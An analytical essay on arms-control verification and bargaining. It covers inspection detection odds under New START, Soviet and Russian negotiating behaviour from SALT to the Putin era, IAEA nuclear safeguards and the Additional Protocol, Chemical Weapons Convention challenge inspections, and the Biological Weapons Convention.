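Suppose a country declares 50 sites, and inspectors with a quota of 18 visits a year use them on 18 different sites chosen at random. If the country is breaking the rules at one of the 50, the chance that inspectors visit it that year is 18 ÷ 50, or 36 per cent.

If five sites are breaking the rules, it is easier to work out the chance of missing them all. The inspectors leave 32 sites unvisited, and all five violators must be among them:

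(32/50) × (31/49) × (30/48) × (29/47) × (28/46) ≈ 0.095

The chance of visiting at least one of the five is therefore about 90 per cent. If a violation continues at a single site for three years and the inspectors draw a new random sample each year, the chance that they visit the site at least once is 1 − 0.64³, or about 74 per cent. Under these conditions, a government might risk a brief violation at one base, but a large or lasting one would be reckless.

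These figures give the chance of visiting the violating base, and a visit does not always expose the cheating. If the base has 50 missiles, five carry extra warheads, and the inspectors open only one missile, they have a 10 per cent chance of picking one of those five. The chance of detection in a year then falls from 36 per cent to 3.6 per cent. Real inspectors would do better because they could use satellite images and the data exchange to decide where to go.

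The negotiators of 1963 had argued over whether to allow three or seven visits to investigate tremors that might come from almost anywhere in the Soviet Union. A declaration gives inspectors a finite list of sites to check, which is why 18 visits can achieve so much. But these inspections would not reach weapons hidden at an undeclared 51st site, even if inspectors visited all 50 declared sites. Satellites might well detect an undeclared field of silos. They would be much less likely to detect a few hundred spare warheads in a storage bunker, but New START did not limit those.

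## How Soviet negotiators bargained, according to those who studied them

Soviet governments resisted foreign inspectors for most of four decades. Mikhail Gorbachev's government then accepted them within about two years of his taking power. The American officials who faced Soviet delegations wrote a great deal about them, and they agree fairly well on how Soviet negotiators behaved, but not on why. The reason matters in practice because other governments could only adapt to a lasting habit of Russian political culture, but if Soviet negotiators used a tactic because it worked, they might drop it once it stopped working.

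### Who wrote the accounts

Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation in SALT I, and Raymond Garthoff, one of his advisers, published accounts of those talks. Kissinger's private channel to the Soviet ambassador had bypassed their delegation, so they had complaints about Washington as well as Moscow. Paul Nitze represented the Defense Department on the same delegation. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter of a book on Nitze's career, stresses that he did not control American decisions and that his basic aims differed from those of Nixon and Kissinger, who wanted an agreement to support their wider policy of détente.

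Edward Rowny, an army general who led the American START delegation in its first years, summarised his experience in ten "commandments" for the *New York Times* in January 1986. *Chess Versus Video Games* (Thompson, 2020) lists them, and they include being patient, keeping secrets and being wary of negotiating at the eleventh hour. "Russians play chess; we play video games," Rowny wrote. He thought Soviet officials would wait decades for a favourable moment, while Americans thought in four-year election cycles.

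William Van Cleave, an adviser to the SALT delegation until 1971, gave the most detailed early criticism. He testified in July 1972, two months after the signing of SALT I, to a subcommittee chaired by Senator Henry Jackson, and the U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* (1973) contains the transcript. Congress also commissioned much longer studies from its own researchers. Whelan's *Soviet diplomacy and negotiating behavior* (1979), written for the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, runs to 573 pages, and a sequel with the same title (1988) covers the following decade. Wheeler later listed lessons from the memoirs of presidents, ministers and chief negotiators, treating American and Russian conduct separately.

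Soviet accounts came later. *The Big Five* (1995), by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, describes how Moscow made its decisions. Detinov, a general, had served in the Soviet delegation under Yuri Nazarkin, who has written his own account of START. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, has drawn lessons from the same talks.

Many of these people were arguing for or against a treaty. Van Cleave and Jackson, who had invited him, both thought SALT I was a bad agreement. Nazarkin defends START, which he helped negotiate. Their descriptions of particular meetings are probably more reliable than their explanations, especially when an American and a Soviet writer describe the same habit.

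### What Soviet negotiators did

Soviet delegations liked to settle general principles before discussing details. American officials had spent much of 1969 on technical studies of possible limits, and in the spring of 1970 they presented two detailed packages. According to Van Cleave, the Soviet delegation avoided numbers and kept repeating its basic principles. After only two months, pressure grew in Washington to try something else, and the United States offered a third package, the "August 4 proposal", designed to meet Soviet objections. Van Cleave compared the experience to playing a slot machine, which a player can kick when it keeps the coin but cannot reason with.

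Wheeler adds that once the parties had agreed on a principle, Soviet negotiators would haggle over how to apply it, wearing down the other side a second time. American diplomats knew about this danger before the Cold War. In April 1933 George Kennan, then a junior official in Riga, sent Washington a report on phrases in Soviet commercial treaties that had failed to protect the other party. That November, American officials negotiating diplomatic recognition with Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted the kind of language Kennan had warned about. Kennan suspected that the Roosevelt administration wanted to avoid a fight at home and preferred not to look too closely.

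Undefined terms could serve the same purpose, as the word "heavy" did in SALT I. But sometimes both governments wanted the vagueness. At the Washington summit of December 1987, they still disagreed about whether the ABM Treaty allowed tests of space-based defences. Their joint statement committed them to observe the treaty "as signed in 1972" while conducting research and testing "as required, which are permitted by the ABM Treaty". They also promised not to withdraw for "a specified period", but did not say how long it would be. Nazarkin calls this a "lip-stick compromise" and says each side kept interpreting it in its own way. The leaders needed something encouraging to announce, and the unsettled question blocked START for nearly two more years.

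Soviet negotiators repeated themselves for years if necessary. In September 1989 the United States invited Soviet experts to visit two laboratories working on missile defence. Eight scientists went that December, along with Nazarkin, who calls himself their political "commissar". At every meeting he recited "in a robotic fashion" that the ABM Treaty must stand as signed and ratified in 1972. The scientists were plainly fascinated by the equipment.

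Van Cleave's most serious charge was that the Soviet side made demands it expected Washington to refuse, then presented dropping them as concessions. His example was the demand to count American aircraft based near the Soviet Union. He also described American negotiators retreating on missile defence while the Soviet delegation insisted throughout on defending capitals. The United States had planned a system at 12 sites. By 1971 press reports put its position at defences for four missile fields, then three, then two. It finally accepted one, plus a site around Washington that Congress was unlikely to fund. The Soviet delegation could hold its position partly because the August 4 proposal had offered to limit defences to capitals as part of a package, and Moscow accepted that limit but rejected the rest.

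Moscow gave some ground of its own in May 1971, on aircraft and on offensive missiles, so Van Cleave overstated the case when he agreed with Jackson that Soviet positions had not changed. The American position on missiles also worsened, but this had little to do with bargaining. Delay helped Moscow because the Soviet Union kept building launchers during the talks. By Van Cleave's figures, it had 1,200 or 1,300 long-range missile launchers when the talks opened in 1969, against about 1,700 American ones. By May 1971 it had about 2,000. A freeze at existing levels would have favoured the United States at the start and the Soviet Union 18 months later.

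Delay also helped Soviet negotiators when the other side had a deadline. Rowny warned that they held back until the last minute because they knew American leaders had to answer to the public. The standard example is the Moscow summit of May 1972, when Nixon and Kissinger concluded the SALT I agreements themselves while members of the American delegation waited in Helsinki. Arms Control Wonk (2012) criticises them for working against a deadline without their negotiating team or their own translators. But the summit was a deadline for Brezhnev too, and he received Nixon even though American forces had mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, two weeks earlier.

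Soviet secrecy surprised the Americans because it extended to Soviet diplomats. In *Cold Dawn* (1973), a history of SALT I, John Newhouse describes how General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer in the Soviet delegation, took an American delegate aside and told him the Americans had no reason to reveal what they knew about Soviet forces to the delegation's civilians. Such matters, Ogarkov said, concerned only the military.

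Stalin's government also used spies. Wheeler reports that at the Yalta conference of February 1945, Stalin had confidential information from at least one senior member of the American delegation about what the Americans planned to offer. Wheeler identifies the source as Alger Hiss of the State Department, who appears to have met a Soviet intelligence officer every afternoon. This is weak evidence about arms control, because historians have argued over Hiss for decades and Yalta was a conference on the post-war settlement. Intelligence certainly influenced the later talks, but it helped both sides. In June 1991 American negotiators tried to redefine a "new type" of missile so that it had to differ more from older ones. Nazarkin's experts realised that the Americans had learned of a mobile missile under development in the Soviet Union and wanted the treaty to treat it as an existing type, which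 the Soviet side prevented.

Small points of procedure mattered as well. Rowny recalled that the two governments had agreed before START began to have equal numbers of negotiators, but at the first meeting the Soviet side had one more than the Americans. Rowny called a recess, sent for an adviser and appointed him a negotiator. Viktor Karpov, his Soviet counterpart, smiled and said Rowny couldn't blame him for trying.

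### Who gave the instructions

The Soviet government's internal decision-making helps explain some of this behaviour. Five organisations prepared the instructions for arms-control talks: the Central Committee of the Communist Party, the Foreign Ministry, the Defence Ministry, the KGB and the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised the arms industry. Their officials met at three levels, and ministers or the top leadership approved the result. Nazarkin says that agreeing on instructions in this body, known as the "Five", was as difficult as negotiating with the Americans, but he thinks it was necessary because each member looked after a different aspect of security.

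The military had the strongest position because it controlled the information about weapons. In *Soviet Strategic Conduct and the Prospects for Stability*, a 1980 study for the US Air Force, Lambeth concluded that the General Staff alone decided which weapons the country needed. As far as he could tell, civilian leaders set broad goals and budgets and otherwise left the planners alone. The Soviet Union had no legislature that questioned individual weapons programmes and no independent experts who could challenge the military's figures. Ogarkov's request in SALT I was therefore consistent with how his government worked, though it looked odd to the Americans.

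A delegate with no authority to depart from his instructions can do little but repeat them. In late 1989 Nazarkin and his American counterpart, Richard Burt, talked informally about limiting sea-launched cruise missiles outside the treaty. The *New York Times* reported their "thinking aloud", and Nazarkin's superiors reprimanded him for departing from his formal instructions. The governments eventually settled the issue along the lines the two men had discussed.

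An idea could also take years to win approval within the Soviet government. The Soviet Union long refused to sign START unless the United States made a binding promise not to leave the ABM Treaty. In February 1986 Nazarkin suggested to the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that Moscow drop this condition and instead warn that it would leave START if the Americans violated the ABM Treaty. Shevardnadze took notes and said nothing. Moscow adopted the idea in September 1989, after Nazarkin had become head of the delegation. Soviet negotiators had needed those three and a half years to persuade their own government, though an American who saw only the announcement might have thought they had been holding the concession in reserve.

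Poor coordination could look like deceit. In October 1990 the two foreign ministers agreed on a package that would halve the Soviet force of heavy missiles. Nazarkin's instructions also required a right to replace eliminated silos with new ones, but gave no reason. When Burt asked for one, Nazarkin explained informally that the military might have to move missiles if Kazakhstan, where 104 of them stood, became politically unstable. Two days later, in Moscow, the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked his Soviet counterpart, Dmitry Yazov, why the Soviet Union planned to replace silos. Yazov, who had no arms-control experts with him, answered that it had no such plans. This was true, since the General Staff only wanted to keep the option open. Cheney went home and said that the Russians had deceived Secretary of State Baker. Only a formal letter from two Soviet ministers settled the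 matter. Nazarkin suspects that Cheney was using the episode against START.

Some Soviet officials wanted no treaty. At a meeting of the Five on 30 March 1990, Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for defence, turned a discussion of how to count bomber weapons into an argument about whether the country needed START. Four days later the *Washington Post* published a well-informed article that listed Soviet concessions and hardly mentioned American ones. Baklanov cited it as proof that even the Americans thought the treaty served only their interests. Gorbachev overruled him. In August 1991, three weeks after the treaty was signed, Baklanov took part in the failed coup against Gorbachev.

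American negotiators had many of the same difficulties. In a history that Nazarkin quotes, Michael Beschloss and Strobe Talbott write that Burt reached tentative deals that Washington then rejected, often on the personal instructions of the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft. Van Cleave complained that in SALT I the agencies in Washington bargained so hard with each other that their proposal was already a compromise when the Soviet delegation first saw it, and left no room for further compromise. The main difference was that the Americans argued more publicly. Soviet officials could read about American disagreements in the newspaper, while American officials had to guess at disagreements in Moscow and often assumed there were none.

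### Counting concessions

Memoirs describe the episodes their authors remember, and a failed tactic may be less memorable than a successful one. Lloyd Jensen, a political scientist, tried to be more systematic. In a 1984 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, he measured the concessions each side made in 23 rounds of SALT between 1969 and 1979.

To code a negotiation this way, a researcher works out each side's position at the start of a round and scores any movement towards the other side's position. The scores make it possible to compare rounds, but each one requires a judgement, and the text of a proposal doesn't show whether a demand was serious. At Vladivostok, for example, Brezhnev dropped his demand for a higher Soviet total, which a coder could score as a large concession. If he had made the demand only to give it up, as Van Cleave would have suspected, the score should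 be close to zero.

Twenty-three rounds is also a very small sample, and the rounds were not really independent, because the same disputes continued from one to the next. A pattern in the scores could easily be due to chance.

Coding can also make one side look more generous than it was. In SALT I the Americans made detailed proposals while the Soviet delegation avoided numbers. Coders can see when a government changes a number it has proposed, but they may miss a shift in the real position of a government that has stated only principles.

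Rowny wrote that Soviet officials saw compromise as a weakness, which suggests that a hard line would get more out of them than a concession. Scores of this kind could not prove him right, because even if Soviet concessions followed tough American rounds, the toughness may not have caused them. Washington may have taken a harder line when Congress had just funded a new weapon, and the weapon may have worried Moscow more than anything the delegation said. Soviet negotiators also tended to concede late, so a concession that was coming anyway could easily follow a tough American round. And the hard line sometimes failed, as with Carter's 1977 proposal for deep cuts.

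*Negotiating Strategic Arms Control, 1969-1979* (Stoll and McAndrew, 1986) used Jensen's data to compare two general bargaining patterns. In cooperative reciprocity, a negotiator answers concessions with concessions and firmness with firmness. In inverse reciprocity, the negotiator gives way to a firm opponent and takes advantage of a soft one. Stoll and McAndrew wrote three versions of each pattern as computer routines and compared their predictions with what the two governments did. The cooperative versions matched more often.

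Their result fits the view that Soviet negotiators tended to return concessions somewhat better than the view that they respected only strength, but the data are too limited to settle the argument. The result also has all the weaknesses of the scores it is based on. If both governments made concessions before a summit because both leaders wanted something to sign, the record would look like reciprocity even if neither was responding to the other.

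### Culture, weakness or ordinary bargaining

Lambeth attributed Soviet conduct to military doctrine, which he traced to "a unique political culture and historical tradition". In his account, American strategists thought the safest way to deter nuclear war was to leave each society vulnerable to the other. Soviet planners thought the best deterrent was a force able to fight and win, so they saw no reason to help make their own country more vulnerable. Lambeth expected that talks such as SALT would only ever make minor adjustments to the arms race. Rowny gave more weight to communist ideology and to Soviet patience, which he thought could last for centuries.

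The history of missile defence is difficult to reconcile with a fixed Soviet outlook. In January 1964 William Foster, the head of the American arms-control agency, suggested over lunch with the Soviet ambassador that both countries give up large missile-defence systems. The Soviet government was already building one and considered defence moral and offence immoral. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reportedly told President Johnson that giving up defensive weapons was the most absurd proposition he had ever heard. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, and by the mid-1980s it was defending the treaty against an American president who wanted to build a missile shield. The two governments had exchanged positions in twenty years. Russian culture can hardly explain both Soviet positions, but a shift in which side had the more promising technology explains them quite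 well.

Lambeth thought that Moscow accepted limits when the alternative looked worse, and that it accepted those in the 1972 treaty to head off American technology. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't distinguish the Soviet Union from most other governments.

Gorbachev's years in power are close to a test of the supposed causes, because some changed while others stayed the same. Soviet officials had the same history and language, the Five still wrote the instructions, and Nazarkin's superiors still punished him for improvising. But the leader and his ideas were new, and the economy was failing. Soviet policy then changed more in six years than in the previous forty, as the inspections and missile cuts of the INF and START treaties showed.

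The cultural explanation does worst in this test. Its defenders could reply that the generals kept their old doctrine and Gorbachev overruled them, and Baklanov's resistance supports this. But in that case the change of leader mattered more than the doctrine. The bureaucratic explanation better accounts for how Soviet delegations behaved, since they still read from scripts and conceded late under Gorbachev, but it cannot explain why their concessions became much larger.

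The effects of Gorbachev's ideas are harder to separate from those of his country's weakness, because both favoured concessions. *Elusive Equality*, an Emory University thesis on the INF Treaty, emphasises new ideas and personal relationships in his decision to stop pursuing nuclear equality. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that START I was a triumph for Washington's conception of stability, which suits an explanation based on power. The timing gives some support to ideas. Gorbachev made his main concessions on inspection in 1987, when his government was still in firm control. Wheeler describes Soviet authority as eroding daily by the first half of 1991, yet Soviet negotiators kept their mobile missiles and won the argument over the new one. If weakness alone produced concessions, the worst ones should have come last. The most likely explanation is that economic trouble gave Gorbachev a reason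 to end the arms race and his ideas made the concessions acceptable, though one leader's career is limited evidence.

Much of the behaviour needs no special explanation. Wheeler's general advice to negotiators is to raise a vital issue "over and over again" and not to fear opening with maximum demands, two of the habits for which Van Cleave criticised the Soviets. American negotiators did the same when they could. According to Nazarkin, they did not challenge the 600-kilometre threshold for air-launched cruise missiles that Soviet negotiators proposed at Reykjavik in 1986, but later asked for 1,500 kilometres and took years to come back down. In the missile defence talks, about 20 Americans and three Soviet officials recited the same arguments to each other in meeting after meeting, and Nazarkin thought the Americans were imitating real negotiations.

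The lasting difference was probably in staffing and politics. At a party in Geneva in November 1989, the American negotiator Edward Ifft joked that every four years the Soviet Union promoted its negotiators while the United States purged its own. Andrei Gromyko argued every small point as if it mattered, linked each one to all the others, and knew the history of each issue because he had often been present for it. Wheeler therefore warns American governments against changing their experts too often. An impatient government with inexperienced negotiators would have trouble with any well-prepared opponent.

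### Patience without trust

Sokov calls patience the greatest virtue in negotiation. He thinks governments sometimes make unacceptable proposals because they do not quite understand what worries the other side, and that delegations need weeks or months of daily meetings to find out. By his count, the two countries were negotiating for all but about five years between 1969 and 1991, but for only about five years between 1992 and 2025. He does not consider one- or two-day meetings held twice a year to be negotiation, because they leave time for little more than formal statements.

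He also argues that governments do not need to trust each other to begin or finish talks, because distrust is the reason for having a treaty with verification. Individual negotiators can develop some trust, which is separate and useful in its own way. By the summer of 1991 the only START issues left were military ones that the delegations could not settle. At the American ambassador's party in Geneva on 4 July, Nazarkin took aside Linton Brooks, who had succeeded Burt, and the two agreed that only the chiefs of their armed forces could settle them. Nazarkin asked Brooks to find out whether General Colin Powell would be available. Brooks called back within hours to say that Powell would be, if the meeting took place in Washington. Nazarkin could then present the idea to Moscow as one that Powell supported, and Moscow agreed. The presidents signed the treaty on 31 July.

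Sokov observes that talks speed up once negotiators have made the hardest compromises. The desire to finish begins to outweigh caution, and ministries start deciding in favour of agreement. He sees this as a reason to keep delegations working. In 1988, a commission led by the American strategists Fred Iklé and Albert Wohlstetter saw the same tendency as a danger. It warned that when governments value the arms-control process for the good relations it brings, leaders face constant pressure to make concessions on weapons and find it harder to complain about cheating.

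Both can be right, since momentum helps to complete a bad treaty as well as a good one. Sokov's own examples suggest a limit to what patience can achieve. Talks on conventional forces in Europe began in the 1970s and stayed deadlocked until the mid-1980s, when the governments abandoned the old mandate and negotiated a new one. They reached a treaty in 1990. The long-stalled test-ban talks produced a partial agreement only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders. In each case, something outside the talks seems to have changed first. Patient delegations could respond quickly to the change, but they could not have caused it. Sokov partly accepts this, saying that a shared interest is not enough without a political decision to act on it.

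### Negotiating with Putin's Russia

Complaints about Russian negotiators continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, even though communist ideology and the Five were gone. Albertson worked on New START and its implementation as an American official. His *Negotiating with Putin's Russia* (2021) examines what he calls a "lost decade" after the treaty was signed in 2010, when the United States and Russia made no further progress on strategic arms.

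Albertson argues that Vladimir Putin's arms-control strategy is in effect Russia's, because nuclear policy in Moscow is set at the top and Putin has been there long enough to fill the bureaucracy with people who share his views. He sees Putin as an opportunist who distrusts the United States and prefers small immediate gains to long-term solutions, rather than as a supporter or opponent of arms control in principle. Over the years this attitude grew into what Albertson calls a "treasuring of grievances", in which Russian officials keep returning to past wrongs and their bureaucracy can no longer turn its complaints into concrete proposals. He regards this as a return to an old Soviet tactic.

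Russian delegates may use their grievances as an excuse for delay and also believe them. Some of the grievances have an obvious origin. Putin's early experience of arms control included the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Albertson himself thinks that Putin's sense of how the United States treated him should be central to any analysis.

Albertson says that American governments after 2010 tried two approaches that had worked in the Cold War. One was to offer easy agreements to repair relations. The other was to build up American forces and present demands, on the theory that Russia needed a treaty more than the United States did and could not afford an arms race. Russia responded to neither. This counts against any simple rule that Moscow gives way to strength, but it is not a clean test, because Russia's bargaining position had improved. Russia had modernised its long-range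 nuclear forces and was developing new kinds, while the American modernisation programme was only beginning.

Albertson mostly blames Moscow, but he addresses his advice to Washington because that is the side Americans can change. He says Washington should decide what it wants, avoid ruling things out before talks begin, and bring a concrete proposal. He also regrets that the delegations are no longer in constant contact and that the officials who spent their careers on the subject are gone. He and Sokov largely agree on this, but they differ about how close the two governments came to success. Albertson describes a flurry of meetings in 2020 at the end of a decade without results, while Sokov believes that the working groups of that summer and autumn nearly succeeded. Sokov also thinks that both governments lacked the will to negotiate. New working groups showed some promise in the winter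 of 2021–22, but the United States suspended them over the invasion of Ukraine. When Washington wanted to resume in 2023, Russia refused.

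## Treaties on technologies with civilian uses, 1970–1997

The missiles in SALT, INF and START had few civilian counterparts, and by the 1970s analysts could usually tell a missile silo from a space-launch pad. Much other dangerous technology is harder to classify. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a vaccine laboratory has much of the equipment that a germ-weapons programme would need. Specialists call technology "dual-use" if it has both permitted civilian uses and restricted or military ones. Three treaties on such technology entered into force between 1970 and 1997. Inspectors check nuclear material under the NPT and visit factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

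### Accounting for nuclear material

The NPT relies on inspections of government-owned nuclear plants, which the board of consultants behind the Baruch Plan had thought hopeless. It lets members without nuclear weapons enrich uranium and separate plutonium, provided that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, can check that none of the material goes missing. After 1970, the agency's members negotiated a model agreement for these checks. According to Mayhew and colleagues, it covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities and provides for inspections, sampling, seals and cameras.

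The work resembles an audit. A government declares the design of each plant and the material in it, and the operator records everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors compare these records with the government's reports. They then weigh and measure a random selection of containers, and send small samples to a laboratory. They put seals on containers they have checked and cameras over the storage areas, so that they need not measure everything again on the next visit. A broken seal does not prove theft, but it means that someone has to repeat the measurements. About once a year the operator takes stock of the whole plant, and the inspectors reconcile the result with the books:

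material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 900, it should have 500 left. If the stocktaking finds 494, the missing six kilograms may be a measurement error or residue in the pipes, or somebody may have taken them.

Nuclear material is easy to account for at most reactors, because the fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count. It is much harder at plants that handle powders and liquids. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly the amount for which Japan designed its Rokkasho plant, and the yearly balance has a standard error of one per cent, or 80 kilograms. To keep the false-alarm probability at 5 per cent, inspectors should raise an alarm only when more than about 132 kilograms seem to be missing. If someone takes eight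 kilograms, the chance of an alarm is about 6 per cent, barely higher than if nothing had been taken. The chance reaches 95 per cent only if someone takes about 263 kilograms.

Inspectors at such a plant would take inventory more often and rely more on cameras and seals, so safeguards would be stronger than this suggests. But accounting alone cannot protect a very large plant, even if the auditors are honest.

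### How much, and how soon

The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is eight kilograms. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* quotes the definition as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure allows for waste during manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms, and critics have long argued that a skilled team could build a bomb with less.

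The agency also has goals for how quickly it should notice a loss. The standard goals in the IAEA safeguards glossary are as follows.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time in which to detect a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Either of these in spent reactor fuel | As above | Three months |
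| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These times are meant to match how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency assumes that the country has already built and tested everything else, which is sensibly pessimistic. However, the agency estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb parts takes seven to ten days, so a monthly check might reveal that the metal was missing only after the bomb was finished. Low-enriched uranium allows more time for detection because it needs further enrichment.

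### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards. Through the 1980s, inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at undeclared sites elsewhere. Its main method used large magnets to bend beams of uranium, so that the lighter atoms curved more sharply and could be collected separately. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, and few people expected anyone to try it again.

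Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the programme. The UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying the magnets away from a military site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Inspectors later learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also planned to make a bomb within months from the highly enriched fuel in its safeguarded reactors, but the war interrupted that plan.

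The inspectors had correctly accounted for the material Iraq declared, but their routine visits did not extend to the other buildings, including undeclared ones within walking distance. The agency had the legal power to request "special inspections" elsewhere, but it had no information about where to look and was not in the habit of using the power. This was the same problem as the undeclared 51st site.

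The case of North Korea showed soon afterwards that better measurement could expose a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated plutonium only once, in a small amount. Laboratory analysis of samples from the plant indicated that it had done so several times. In 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused.

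### The Additional Protocol

In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, written principally by Laura Rockwood, a co-author of Mayhew's. A country that accepts it must declare far more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, enrichment research, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of certain equipment, and plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site at two hours' notice if they are already there, and most other places at 24 hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths to look for microscopic particles of uranium, whose composition shows how far the uranium has been enriched.

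Inspectors under the old system checked whether all the declared material was there, while the protocol also has them check whether the declaration is complete. A country could still hide a plant that nobody suspects, because inspectors cannot go wherever they like. But hiding one in a building next to an inspected site, as Iraq had done, would run a high risk of discovery. In return for accepting the protocol, a country may have its declared material checked less often if the agency concludes that it has no undeclared nuclear activities.

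The protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary, and a government planning to cheat has good reason not to sign. The NPT also does not require the nuclear powers to accept comprehensive safeguards.

### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies the same rules to all its members. It entered into force in April 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks their compliance. The convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including chemicals unknown in 1993. The negotiators also drew up three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to make inspection manageable.

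| Schedule | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical weapons and their closest ingredients, with very few peaceful uses | Sarin, a nerve agent |
| 2 | Chemicals that could make weapons and have modest industrial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and one step from mustard gas |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Phosgene, a gas used in the First World War and now in plastics |

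Governments declare plants that handle more than set amounts of these substances. They also declare many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because the equipment might be convertible. In a routine inspection, a team tours the plant, compares its records and equipment with the declaration, and may take samples. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative. By June 2014, inspectors had visited more than 2,000 of the over 5,000 declared industrial sites.

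OPCW (2025) reports that inspectors made 200 visits to industrial sites in 2024, including 137 to plants making unlisted chemicals and 11 to Schedule 1 sites. Schedule 1 visits took about 21 inspector-days on average, compared with about eight for visits to plants making unlisted chemicals. If there are still some 5,000 industrial sites, inspectors reach about one in 25 each year. That coverage is thin, but the convention has an excellent record on declared weapons. Eight countries declared stockpiles, and by July 2023 OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of all of them, including more than 70,000 tonnes of the most dangerous category.

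China, which has the world's largest chemical industry, received its 500th industry inspection in November 2024, according to OPCW (2024). Inspections continue even though the companies and their competitors' governments have trade secrets.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The convention's routine visits cover declared sites, but any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The suspected country has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only if 31 members vote against it within 12 hours. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival and must take inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours after they land. The inspectors can watch vehicles leaving while the two sides negotiate access inside the site. The host must let them in within 108 hours after they land.

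Negotiators made challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention tolerable through managed access. The host may cover secret equipment, lock away papers, turn off computers, and limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which they choose at random. It may also restrict sample analysis to showing whether chemicals relevant to the convention are present. If the host shields something, it must try to address the inspectors' concern in another way. A company with a secret paint recipe, for example, could let inspectors test a vat for nerve agents without revealing the recipe. Managed access works better for chemicals than for many other technologies because a sample can give a narrow answer. It is less reassuring when the covered equipment is what inspectors suspect.

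By July 2025, 28 years after the convention entered into force, no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The organisation has practised for one, and announced the completion of a trial in the United States in August 2001. OPCW (2025) told its council that the secretariat may not open investigations itself, so only member states can take decisive action on an allegation.

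In the first five years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection. Requesting one carries risks for the accuser. If inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim innocence, even if it moved the evidence in time. Choosing the right building may reveal that the accuser has a spy or intercepted a message. The suspect can also respond by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own laboratories. The United States shared this worry, and in 1998 Congress authorised the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain.

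Governments also have milder options than a challenge inspection. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can ask the council to clarify a doubtful situation, and can seek a special meeting of all members if it has no satisfactory answer after 60 days. Since 2013 the OPCW has sent special missions to Syria and elsewhere without calling them challenge inspections. Each year without a request for a challenge inspection probably makes the first one look more hostile. Practical arrangements have also suffered. In May 2025, 51 members had still not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, although the convention requires it.

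Syria was the most obvious place to try a challenge inspection. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, which inspectors thought they had eliminated by 2016. SIPRI reports that OPCW investigations later proved Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. After an attack on Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian facilities. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

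The argument is reasonable, since Russia could not have blocked the request alone. But Syria could still have obstructed the inspectors, and an inspection might have confirmed what the allies already believed without giving them a way to stop Syria. An OPCW fact-finding team reached Syria that week and waited several days for access to Douma. The full extent of Syria's programme remained unclear until the government fell in December 2024. The new government has promised to help inspectors dismantle what is left.

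### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force from 1975, bans the development, production and possession of germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It requires no declarations and created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union opposed inspections, and Western governments did not insist on them. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought germs had little military value.

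The Soviet government then enlarged its own biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme. Scientists studied plague, smallpox and anthrax, and engineers built plants that could produce germs in bulk. Some of the scientists later said they had assumed the United States was doing the same, and the treaty gave them no way to find out that the American programme had stopped.

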